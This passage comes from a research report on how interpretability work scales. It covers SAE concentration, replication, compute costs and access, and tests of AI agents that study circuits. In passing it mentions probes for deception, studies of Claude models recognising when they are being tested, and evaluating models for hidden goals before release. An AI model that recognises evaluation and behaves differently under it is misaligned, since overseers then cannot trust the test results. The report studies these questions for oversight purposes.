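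SAEs also did better in a later study. Wu and colleagues had suggested that better labels might improve their results, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested this in *Steering LLMs?*. They matched features to the topic tags that people give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, SAE steering came close to the LoRA score in AxBench, though it still trailed prompting. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches and dropped features that seemed unlikely to steer well. They showed that some features steer well, but a user may not find one for the concept they need.

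### Duplication and concentration

Two people who get the same result have duplicated work. The SAE episode was mostly concentration, meaning that many researchers relied on the same method. The ten variants of 2024 were different from each other, so a sign-up sheet for projects would not have prevented any of them. But if the method proved less useful than the researchers hoped, much of their work would lose value together.

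Concentrating on one method can lower the field's chance of success even if no two projects overlap. Suppose 100 researchers can choose among five methods, each with an independent 20% chance of proving useful. If 20 people work on each, the chance that at least one method succeeds is 67%. If all 100 choose the same one, the chance is 20%, unless the extra people greatly improve its odds.

Newcomers sometimes do repeat each other's easy projects, but having many people work on the same method can also help. A method may need enough people to write the software, train the large versions and work out how to test them, and a field that splits into five groups may never reach that number on any one method. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produced Gemma Scope, SAEBench and a shared training library, and later critics used all three. It is fair to count these tools as a benefit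 of that work, but building them probably didn't take so many people.

People can avoid duplication by announcing what they are working on, but concentration is harder to avoid because each person may be choosing well for themselves. A student who wants a supervisor, working code and interested reviewers should probably join the biggest group, even if a funder would rather have that student try something else.

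### When repeating a project helps

The arithmetic above was too harsh in counting every repeat as a waste. Several groups compared SAE probes with ordinary ones at about the same time. Smith and colleagues mention Kantamneni and Engels, as well as groups at Apollo Research and Anthropic. The Apollo group looked for deception and found that ordinary probes did better, while the Anthropic group looked for dangerous biology questions and found a slight advantage for SAEs. Smith and colleagues say their own probing result was disheartening but would not have made them change course by itself. They were persuaded partly by other groups' negative results, on probing and on other tasks.

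Repeats can also expose errors in positive results. Researchers had described attention head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a "previous-token" head, one that attends mainly to the piece of text just before the current one. When an AI agent built by Haklay and colleagues studied this head, its experiments did not consistently show that pattern. Haklay and colleagues then checked 150 examples of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

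The original label came from the puzzle about Mary and John, and the head may well behave as described on that puzzle. But a short label like "previous-token head" is easy to reuse without that context, and anyone who relied on it for ordinary text would be wrong more often than right. Haklay and colleagues also found that several heads in another published circuit did not consistently behave as described.

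Repeating an earlier project to check its finding can be well worth a newcomer's time. If ten later projects would build on a finding that has a one in five chance of being wrong, a repeat that reliably catches the error takes the work of one project and saves two on average. Beginners also learn a lot from an experiment whose answer they can look up, because they can tell when they have made a mistake.

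Accidental repeats are much less valuable. When 50 people pick at random from 50 projects, about 13 projects get two or more people and 18 get nobody. Which projects get repeated depends on chance, not on how much others rely on them. Two researchers on the same project may never compare results, especially if the slower one gives up after seeing the other's paper. A field that wants replication would do better to choose which projects to repeat and make clear that repeating them counts as a contribution.

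### Have the first hundred people taken the easy problems?

Kidd's *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, MATS's 2024 interview study, sorted researchers into Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers. A reader commented that employers' demand for Iterators is a limited guide to impact. The reader argued that if 100 people already work on interpretability, they are probably taking most of the easy problems, so additional Iterators will find less to do. The reader added that hiring them could still make sense if advanced AI is coming soon and usable research is needed fast.

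One of the post's authors replied that many interviewees, working on different research agendas, wanted something like 50 more Iterators, with ten Amplifiers to manage them. The author thought each agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators if there were enough managers and, to a lesser extent, enough money. The author saw a huge backlog of experiments and wanted to raise the reader's figure of 100 by a few orders of magnitude.

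They disagree about K, the number of easy projects. If K is 50 and people pick at random, the reader is right, because 100 people would already have covered about 43 of the projects. If K is 10,000, 100 people would cover more than 99 different projects and 200 would cover about 198, so crowding would barely matter.

A backlog of experiments isn't very good evidence for a large K, though. Each team leader can see their own backlog but not how much of it overlaps with other teams' backlogs. A long backlog also doesn't show that the experiments are worth doing. MATS held its interviews in the winter and spring of 2024, when DeepMind's interpretability team was spending much of its time on SAEs. The team could presumably have kept dozens of Iterators busy with experiments it would later consider a poor use of their time.

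The author's claim that the field was young and changing quickly is better supported. New kinds of model bring new easy problems. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues thought it was much easier to have a massive impact by studying models that reason at length than by working on SAEs, because fewer people had looked at such models. Newcomers who follow last year's tutorial may find most of the easy projects gone, but they may have no competition if they study a behaviour that appeared last month.

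The author also accepted part of the reader's point, that adding more people of the same kind brings diminishing returns. The author thought five Iterators with one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in mechanistic interpretability than 30 Iterators. This is quite a strong claim, because 30 people picking at random from 50 easy projects would cover about 23 of them. If the five Iterators finish one project each, their projects would have to be worth more than four times as much on average for the smaller team to achieve more.

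## How far do computing power and access to models limit an added researcher?

A newcomer with a good supervisor and an original project still needs a model to study and hardware to run it on. One graphics card (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, is enough for a lot of interpretability work, but other projects need hundreds, or permission to look inside a model that its developer keeps private.

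### What projects cost

A researcher has to load a model's parameters into GPU memory before recording or changing its activations. Each parameter usually takes two bytes, so a model with 9 billion parameters needs about 18 gigabytes (GB). *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) prices an RTX 3090, a desktop GPU with 24 GB of memory, at $1,300 and an A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 GB, at $19,000. The table applies those prices to some open-weight models.

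| Model | Memory for the parameters | Fewest GPUs that hold them | Price of those GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest version | 0.25 GB | One RTX 3090 | $1,300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18 GB | One RTX 3090 | $1,300 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54 GB | One A100 | $19,000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | Two A100s | $38,000 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 810 GB | Eleven A100s | $209,000 |

The real bill is higher, because these figures leave out the rest of the machine and the memory that the experiment itself uses.

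Small projects need little computing power. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training and evaluating a toy model took about half an hour on one RTX 3090, and that training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a language model took about a day on one A100. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026) studied two small models of gene activity in cells, using a computer with Apple's own chips to extract the activations. The activations from 18 layers of one model took up 336 GB, which fits on an ordinary external drive.

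*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), a somewhat larger project, looked for signs that Gemma 2 2B plans its output in advance, as Claude did in the rhyme experiment. The work took 250 GPU-hours on a machine with four A40 GPUs, or about two and a half days if all four ran constantly. Finding candidate circuits took about 10 GPU-hours. Nearly all the rest went on steering groups of features to test whether they influenced what the model wrote.

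That project was affordable because Google DeepMind had already trained the SAEs. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 of them, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models and some layers of a third. Training them used over 20% as much computing power as training GPT-3, the 2020 model that preceded ChatGPT. The team also saved about 20 pebibytes of activations to disk, which Google DeepMind (2024) compares to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

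A university group could realistically train one of the 400 SAEs, but not the full set. Training GPT-3 took roughly 3 × 10²³ calculations, and the full set would take a fifth of that, or 6 × 10²². An A100 can do at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, and in practice might manage 40% of that. Four A100s would therefore need almost four years to train the full set, while one A100 would need about two weeks, on average, to train a single SAE.

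*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025) extended the set to five Gemma 3 models with up to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind (2025), this meant storing about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as before.

The new release also includes cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic had used to trace circuits. An SAE rebuilds the activity at one place in a model, whereas a cross-layer transcoder imitates the computation across many layers. It connects every earlier layer to every later one, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples the number of parameters it needs. McDougall and colleagues used specialised code to keep the amount of calculation closer to proportional to the number of layers. Even so, they trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

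Companies don't publish what it costs to study the internals of their best models. These companies have far more hardware than academics do, but their interpretability researchers compete for it with everyone else at the company. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that serves research, model development and customers, and notes that demand has historically exceeded supply.

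The same paper models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety research. With these assumed percentages, moving two percentage points from customers to safety would cut customers' computing power by about 4% and raise safety researchers' by 40%. If the company instead hired 40% more safety researchers and kept safety's share at 5%, each researcher would have almost 30% less computing power than before.

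### What academics have

Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. About 85% had no budget for cloud computing, and 66% rated their satisfaction with their institution's hardware at 3 out of 5 or lower. One respondent said the wait for GPUs could reach two or three days, and a professor at an American liberal arts college had four RTX 3090s in a desktop and no cluster.

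Of the respondents, 57% used GPUs to analyse models, the category of use closest to interpretability. Four GPUs for a few days would have been about enough for the Gemma 2 2B planning project.

The survey was small, and people chose whether to answer it. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is more recent and collects the hardware reported in papers at three leading language-processing conferences. Among papers that reported their GPUs, the median paper's hardware could perform 91 trillion calculations per second in 2020 and 1,248 trillion in 2025, about the same as four A100s. Some of these papers include work by companies, so the typical academic paper may have had less computing power.

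That is nearly a 14-fold increase in five years, but the computing power used to train notable AI models grew much faster. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) says that it has been doubling roughly every five months, which would multiply it by about 4,000 over five years. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures the speed of the hardware and the second measures the total calculation in a training run, but that difference is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

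Having less hardware doesn't seem to make research much less influential. Chen and colleagues found that in each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most GPU capability had 84–90% of the total capability but only 27–32% of the citations. After they adjusted for topic, year, venue and team size, ten times as much capability was associated with a citation ranking only 3.5 percentage points higher among similar papers. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, also found that papers with more computing power tended to get more citations.

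Chen and colleagues could compare only finished papers, so their data don't cover experiments that people never started and can't show that GPUs hardly matter. Someone with four GPUs chooses a question that four GPUs can answer, and may answer it very well.

In an older survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, respondents were more likely to name talent than computing power as a limit on which projects they pursued. They also rejected projects more often for lack of data than for lack of computing power. *Resource Democratization* reports that the survey had more than 500 participants and found few differences between academics and people in industry on this point. The respondents worked across AI, and the models that people most want to understand have grown a great deal since the survey.

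### Researchers and computing power as two inputs

Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs:

Y = [aL^ρ + (1 − a)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, L is the number of researchers and C is computing power, each measured relative to its present level, so all three start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much researchers matter compared with computing power. ρ (rho) measures how well researchers and computing power can replace each other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes, and a field could make up for missing GPUs by hiring enough people. As ρ falls, substitution becomes harder.

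Suppose a is 0.5 and ρ is −1. The formula then simplifies to Y = 1 / (0.5/L + 0.5/C). If L and C both start at 1, output is also 1. Doubling the number of researchers while computing power stays the same raises output to 1 / (0.25 + 0.5), or about 1.33. As the number of researchers keeps growing, 0.5/L approaches zero and output approaches 1 / 0.5 = 2, so hiring alone cannot more than double output.

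As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the square root of L × C when a is 0.5. Doubling the number of researchers then multiplies output by about 1.41, and adding more researchers can keep raising output without limit.

| Researchers, with computing power unchanged | Output at ρ = −1 | Output as ρ approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 4 times | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 3.16 |
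| 100 times | 1.98 | 10.00 |

These values of a and ρ are illustrative, since nobody has estimated them for interpretability. After one doubling, shown in the first row, the two columns are so close that it would be hard to tell which one describes the field. The difference matters after several doublings, or when AI agents suddenly multiply the available labour.

The formula also shows why a funder should look at what a group already has. If ρ = −1, a group that has quadrupled its researchers without buying any GPUs has an output of 1.60. Doubling its researchers from there would raise output by 11%, while doubling its computing power instead would raise it by 67%.

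If researchers and computing power both double, output doubles at any value of ρ. This calculation ignores crowding, since researchers with plenty of GPUs can still choose the same project.

### Five researchers on a much larger workforce

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI systems had replaced every employee at their company, with 30 digital copies of each person thinking 30 times as fast. This would give the company 900 times as much labour for making its models more capable. Its computing power would keep growing at the usual rate, apart from the extra needed to run the copies.

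Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would be the main constraint. One said their company already had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power, so more labour wouldn't speed things up enormously. Estimates of overall progress ranged from about 2 times the normal pace (one researcher's ten years of progress in four or five) to about 20 times (another's sixty years in three).

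In the two-input formula with a at 0.5, multiplying L by 900 doubles output if ρ is −1 and increases it 20-fold if ρ is about −0.07. The five estimates therefore cover almost the whole range between the two columns of the table, and none is close to 900. Someone who thinks computing power is a bottleneck could still expect a large workforce to make progress 20 times faster.

The researchers disagreed about how much more effectively people could use the computing power they had. One thought that even someone who chose and designed experiments almost perfectly wouldn't do much better than competent researchers already do. Others expected big gains from avoiding misguided experiments, stopping unpromising ones early or testing ideas at a smaller scale.

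An interviewee doubted that more researchers would mean proportionally more projects, because people might "create more work for each other" by having to review each other's code.

All five interviewees were talking about making AI systems more capable, which often means training large models. Much interpretability research needs less computing power because the model already exists. The interviewees said that writing the code usually limits small experiments more than running them does. Studies of attention heads in GPT-2 are small experiments of this kind, so an added researcher can do a lot of that work without an added GPU. Work like Gemma Scope is closer to what the interviewees described, because the training itself takes a lot of computing power.

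They also warn that some techniques work only at a large scale. One interviewee said, for instance, that training on human feedback may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2 although it works for GPT-3 and GPT-4. The warning applies quite directly to interpretability, because a researcher can't find the mechanism behind a behaviour in a model too small to have it. A thousand experiments on GPT-2, which need little computing power, wouldn't have revealed how a model recognises that someone is testing it.

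Forethought found the five interviewees through professional networks and considers them most representative of people who expect fast progress. The interviews also date from March 2024, before AI agents did much of the coding. If agents now write the code for an experiment in minutes, researchers on small projects may run short of GPUs sooner than the interviewees would have guessed.

### Looking inside a company's models

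Some experiments need little hardware but are still closed to outsiders. The test-awareness work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, depended on access to the model's activations.

Most people outside the companies that make Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini can only send these models text and read the replies. That is enough to study a model's behaviour, but not to train a probe, steer the model or trace a circuit. Outsiders who want to do those things use open-weight models.

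Interpretability researchers often use weak models. In *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) checked the MMLU score of the largest open-weight model in each of 184 interpretability papers. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets 25%. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40%, although much better open-weight models were available.

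Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that researchers study small models partly because large ones are difficult to run. A model too big for one machine has to be split across several, and the researcher's code has to work with the split. This is plausible, but small models also have fewer parts to understand and more tutorials, so some researchers would probably choose GPT-2 even if a larger model were free and easy to use.

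Some kinds of findings are more likely than others to carry over from open models to a company's newest model. Methods often transfer well. Probes, steering and SAEs all work on models from several developers, so an outsider who improves one of them on Gemma may help someone working on Claude at Anthropic.

Descriptions of what a model does are less reliable. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave Gemma 2 2B a rhyming task like the one given to Claude and found that Gemma improvised instead of planning, though it sometimes planned on programming tasks. A researcher who had studied only one of the two models might have concluded that all language models rhyme the way it does. The models differ greatly in size and training, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

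Most findings that only insiders could make are about particular models before their release, such as the results on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Outsiders could try the same methods on an open-weight model, but their findings would be about that model and would come too late to affect a decision about releasing Claude.

Outsiders also can't check what a company's staff find in its private models. Haklay and colleagues could test the published label of an attention head in Pythia-160M because anyone can download the model. If a description of a feature in Claude is wrong, only Anthropic's staff can discover the error, and they have a lot of other work.

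In McAleese's count, about two-thirds of the full-time equivalents at interpretability organisations were outside Anthropic, mostly at places without a frontier model of their own. Recruiting more people outside frontier model companies therefore adds mainly to research on methods and open-weight models. It adds very few people who can examine a new commercial model before its release, unless a company gives some of them access.

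### Ways to widen access

Fellowships and internships let a few researchers work inside AI companies. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), the report of a workshop for the US National Science Foundation (NSF), lists student internships and joint projects as ways for academics to use company clusters, some with tens of thousands of GPUs. But companies choose whom to admit and what those people may publish. A fellow at an AI company may also spend the whole placement on open-weight models, though other people can then use the results.

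Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the work on circuit-tracing tools that the company released in May 2025. Anthropic had used the method on Claude, and the tools apply it to open-weight models. The fellows worked with Decode Research, the small non-profit behind Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up the features of a released SAE and the texts that activate them. McDougall and colleagues also credit people at Neuronpedia with interactive demonstrations of Gemma Scope 2, including pictures of circuits.

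Users of Neuronpedia don't need a GPU, but they can explore only the models and dictionaries it hosts. For their own experiments on a large model, researchers can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service run by Northeastern University. The NSF awarded $9 million for NDIF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*.

NDIF separates the experiment from the model. A researcher writes ordinary code on a laptop, such as "set these three neurons in layer 16 to 10 and save the output". A library called NNsight turns the code into a list of operations and sends it to a server that already has the model in memory. The server runs the model, makes the changes at the specified points and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

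Several people can use one copy of the model at the same time. On an ordinary university cluster, ten researchers studying Llama 3.1 405B would each need their own copy, which would take at least 110 A100s in total by the arithmetic above. With a shared copy they need 11, although they may have to wait for each other.

NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* mentions more than 100 universities and labs and over 1,000 research citations, and NDIF lists 32 papers that used its tools. These numbers may overstate use of the shared hardware, because the NNsight software also runs on a researcher's own machine and a citation may only mention the software. NDIF's *The Fabric* says that anyone can use NNsight, but that the NSF-funded computers are for people with a US affiliation or collaborator.

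The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a public programme, gives US researchers computing power and other resources. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports that it has supported more than 600 research teams since 2024, on topics ranging from crop pests to cancer treatment. NDIF is one of the projects it supports. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* reports that people at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of national computing resources from 2014 to 2023. Newcomers at other institutions may not know how to apply.

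Researchers may also be unable to use the access they are awarded. *After the Award* (2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to advanced AI, six of them run by frontier AI companies. It warns that an organisation can count a credit or a user account as access even if the researcher never gets permission to use it with the relevant data. Credits for a commercial model usually buy more queries, which interpretability researchers can use to label features or run agents but not to examine the model's internals.

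NDIF's approach could in principle let outside evaluators study a private model. *NDIF resilient ecosystem*, a memo on the project, points out that researchers can inspect and modify a hosted model without a copy of its parameters. An AI company could run such a server itself and let a few approved evaluators test a model for hidden goals before release. The company wouldn't have to hand over the model, but it would have to give the evaluators enough time and trust them to some extent, since recorded activations might help a competitor copy the model.

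### Do shared tools raise output per researcher?

Released SAEs make some projects possible. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs from several developers, including both Gemma Scope releases, Llama Scope and Qwen Scope. Few groups could have trained all of these just to compare them.

Users of shared SAEs depend on what the makers document, though. Qwen Scope's makers had filtered out unusually large activations but had not specified the threshold, so the researchers had to try three. A flaw in a popular SAE could also affect dozens of projects, rather than only the group that made it.

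The benefit of a free tool like Gemma Scope is the difference between the projects its users did and the ones they would have done without it. The GPU time saved is a poor measure of this. If 50 groups use Gemma Scope, they avoid 50 training runs that would each have taken four A100s almost four years, but most of them would never have attempted such a run. They would have trained one small SAE or studied something else. The difference between projects is much harder to measure than GPU time, and it may be negative for a researcher who would otherwise have pursued a better idea.

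Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 nine months after its interpretability team had made SAE research a lower priority. The two decisions are partly compatible, since McDougall and colleagues say they are less excited about new kinds of SAE and would rather see people use the existing ones on real problems, such as finding out why a model hallucinates or gives in to a jailbreak. They also ask for tests of SAEs against simple baselines. Researchers who follow these suggestions might get more out of Gemma Scope 2 than many did out of the first Gemma Scope.

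Nobody has compared similar researchers with and without access to these tools. If NDIF ever had more applicants than room, it could do this fairly easily by admitting some at random and comparing their work with everyone else's two years later. Without such a comparison, a long list of papers may only show that productive researchers are quick to adopt good tools.

In the two-input formula, shared hardware acts like extra computing power for everyone who can use it, which makes each added researcher more valuable. With ρ at −1 and computing power at its present level, doubling the researchers raises output from 1 to 1.33. With twice the computing power, it raises output from 1.33 to 2, which is twice the gain.

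## How well can AI agents do interpretability research?

Extra computing power helps most when a group has enough labour to use it, and AI systems can now supply some of that labour. An **interpretability agent** is an AI system that chooses, runs and interprets experiments on another model's internals. In tests by several research groups in 2026, these agents often reached good explanations but were much less reliable at checking whether an explanation was true.

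### From labelling neurons to designing experiments

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had a language model label neurons based on the texts that activated them most strongly. This saves people a lot of reading, but the model works only from data that someone has already collected. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, point out that such labels rest on limited evidence and that counterexamples may show them to be wrong. For example, if a feature's ten strongest texts are all French articles about football, the model may label it "football" when it responds to French.

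An agent can check this by writing a French recipe and an English match report and measuring the feature's response to each. MAIA, which Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, similarly generated and edited images to find out what a neuron in a vision model responded to. By 2026 several groups had built agents that experiment on language models.

### One agent, step by step

In March 2026, Haklay and colleagues built an agent that studies circuits in language models. A person gives it a task, 20 example prompts and a list of the model components involved. The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.1, has to work out what each component does.

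The agent has four tools. The logit lens translates the activity partway through the model into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt to show how the model's answer changes. The third tool shows which earlier pieces of text an attention head attends to, and the fourth numbers the pieces of text so that the agent can specify where to intervene.

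The agent studies one component at a time. It starts with logit-lens and attention results for ten of the prompts, and then repeats the same steps:

1. It interprets the latest results.
2. It states three to five hypotheses that could explain them.
3. It chooses the next experiments and gives a reason for each. A separate program runs them and returns the results.

The agent stops when it gives a final hypothesis without asking for another experiment. Claude then groups the components by the job they seem to do, using only the agent's descriptions.

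Some of the agent's experiments were quite good, and a careful student might have tried the same ones. On the puzzle about Mary, John and the drink, the agent wrote a prompt that began "Sarah and Michael went to the park" and ended with Sarah talking to someone, to test whether one attention head worked only for sentences about giving. It also replaced the people with a company and a client to test whether the head worked only with human names.

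Haklay and colleagues tested the agent on 143 components from six published circuit analyses. Over three runs, the agent made 6,382 tool calls, with an average of 14.2 calls and 4.5 rounds per component. A second language model, GPT-5, read each of the agent's descriptions and matched it to one of the roles human researchers had reported for that circuit. The agent's answer counted as correct if GPT-5 picked the role the researchers had given that component.

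The agent's results were competitive with the experts' analyses but rarely matched them perfectly. A much simpler baseline did about as well. In it, Claude received the output of the standard tools on ten prompts, with randomly chosen prompts for the patching experiments. It then had to explain each component in one pass, without asking for another experiment or testing a second idea.

On these six tasks, the freedom to choose experiments brought no consistent gain. A standard set of measurements may already contain most of the information needed to explain a small, well-studied circuit. Or the agent's extra experiments may have improved its explanations in ways the test could not detect.

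### Why published answers make a poor test

An agent graded against a human paper can lose points for an accurate answer if the paper is wrong or incomplete. This could happen with the "previous-token" head in Pythia-160M, whose published label was inaccurate on ordinary text.

The scoring is also rather coarse. The published analyses sort each circuit's components into two to seven groups, and GPT-5 had to choose one of those groups. In a circuit with two groups, GPT-5 would choose the right one about half the time even if the description were too vague to be useful.

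Comparing final answers also leaves out how the agent reached them. Suppose two students say that an attention head copies names. One tried five kinds of sentence to rule out other explanations, and the other guessed from a single plot. A supervisor would trust the first student more on the next head, but both would get the same mark on this test. Haklay and colleagues see the agent's ability to revise its ideas as a major advantage over the one-pass system, but their test doesn't score it.

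The most serious problem is that the agent may have learned the answer in training. Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 without letting it run experiments, and it listed specific attention heads by number and described their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of having memorized the circuit. For another task, Claude guessed an algorithm much like the published one, although it did not report knowing the paper.

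This would have been easy to miss, because Claude did not mention recognising the task during its analysis, most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, and it did not reproduce the findings perfectly.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted its experimental results. For each result they made a randomly shuffled copy and then gave the agent a mixture of the two:

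(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

At α = 0 Claude sees the real data, and at α = 1 it sees only the shuffled data. Its accuracy fell substantially once α rose above 0.7, so it was using the data and not just reciting the published answer. Below 0.7 its accuracy barely changed, either because Claude could still detect the pattern through the noise or because it filled in the gaps from memory.

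### A test that needs no published answer

Haklay and colleagues propose a replacement that uses the model itself as the reference. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should barely change the model's predictions.

Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it passes on. The test swaps the first set between two heads and measures how much the model's predictions change, then does the same with the second set. The average of the two changes is the "distance" between the heads. A good grouping should put heads that are close together in the same group.

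The silhouette score measures this. For one head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.20 and b is 0.25, the score is 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2. A head in the wrong group, with a at 0.25 and b at 0.20, would score −0.2. The table shows the average score over all heads for five of the circuits. The figures for the agent and the one-pass system are means over repeated runs.

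| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-pass system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Mary and John, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Tracking objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both AI systems did much better than chance, but the human researchers clearly outperformed both on four of the five circuits. The gap was largest on the last circuit, which has 64 heads, more than twice as many as any other. So the agent seems less expert here than it did in the comparison with published descriptions.

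The scores also varied a lot from run to run. The agent's best run scored higher than the published groups on three of the five circuits. Because the test doesn't need a human answer, a researcher could run the agent fifteen times and keep the most coherent grouping. This is sensible because agent runs are inexpensive, but the researcher would need other evidence that the chosen grouping was right, since the best of fifteen noisy scores will be partly luck.

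The swap test also has an important gap, because it can show that six heads belong together but not that the agent has described their job correctly. An agent that grouped the heads perfectly but mislabeled every group would get a perfect score. Haklay and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

### Circuits built from known programs

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use circuits that nobody has written about. For *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) assembled 84 small models, each trained to carry out a known program. One model reads a list of letters and reports what fraction so far have been "x". An early component detects each "x", and a later one averages over the list. Because the researchers have the programs, they know what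 each of the 163 components in the 84 circuits is for.

Khan and colleagues' agent observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, writes code to test it and tries again if the test refutes the hypothesis. It gets up to three rounds per component. It then gives each component one of five role labels, describes the component's job and says what the whole circuit computes. Khan and colleagues ran the agent with four language models and had people rate its plans for testing hypotheses on a sample of 17 components.

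| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role label | 79% | 76% | 74% | 67% |
| Quality of description (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Correct account of the whole task | 75% | 83% | 63% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 93% | 80% | 52% | 62% |
| Soundness of test plans (0 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

A score of 79% on the role labels is good but not as good as it sounds, because 72 of the 163 components had the same role, so an agent that always gave that label would score 44%. The circuits are also tiny, averaging about two components. If an agent labeled each component correctly 79% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get every label right in 62% of two-component circuits but only about 9% of ten-component circuits.

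The three commercial models had little trouble proposing hypotheses that followed from what they had observed, and human raters gave them an average of 1.94 out of 2 for this. Most of the failures came when the agents had to test their hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its tests often covered only part of the hypothesis.

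Some of these problems look easy to fix. Agents confused array dimensions, called library functions incorrectly or forgot to return a result. Khan and colleagues suggest that better software tools would prevent some of these errors. Better tools would help less when an agent runs an irrelevant experiment without errors.

### Right answers without the experiment

Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without telling it what procedure to follow. Claude Code used the same Claude model as their own agent and described the overall task correctly just as often, about 77% of the time.

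But the agent intervened on the circuit to test its explanation in only 15 of the 31 cases. In another 12 it looked at the model's activity without changing anything, and in the remaining four it worked out the task from example inputs and outputs without loading the model. On a simple circuit, someone who sees that the input "c, x, a" gives "0, 1/2, 1/3" can guess that the output is the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". That guess describes what the model does, but it is not evidence about which component does which part.

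When Khan and colleagues removed the testing stage from their own agent, the share of tasks it described correctly fell from 83% to 69% with Gemini, from 75% to 65% with Claude and from 63% to 60% with GPT-5.4. Most of the correct answers therefore didn't depend on testing. This makes it risky to judge an agent by its answers on easy circuits, because skipping tests will cause more errors on harder ones, where the first guess is more often wrong.

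A case study on a real language model suggests how this can happen. The researchers gave the agent ten components that Llama-3-8B uses, or appears to use, when it adds three numbers. Some look important because their output points towards the right answer, but disabling them hardly changes the model's answer. Claude got eight explanations right and two partly right, while GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong.

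Gemini, which had written the best descriptions of the small synthetic circuits, got only one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause because its activity correlated with the answer. A single circuit is weak evidence about which company's model is best. But a lab that had chosen its agent by average description score on the synthetic benchmark would have chosen the one that did worst on this circuit.

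### Agents that look for features

The agents above started with specific components to study. In practice, a researcher often starts with a topic, such as Spanish or explosives, and has to find the relevant features among many thousands. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a system in which two agents work together to find these features.

The first agent collects prompts on a target topic and on other topics, records how active the model's features are on each, and uses statistical tests to find the features that are more active on the target topic. This produces far too many candidates, so a language model screens them and keeps between 0.2% and 4%. The remaining features responded significantly more to their category than to random text. The categories were five language families, coding, mathematics and harmful content.

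To explain a feature, the second agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature if its current hypothesis is right, and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then scores the hypothesis on seven measures and revises it. The original label described one feature as "knowledge and understanding" expressions about technology, but the agent found that the feature responded to informal French.

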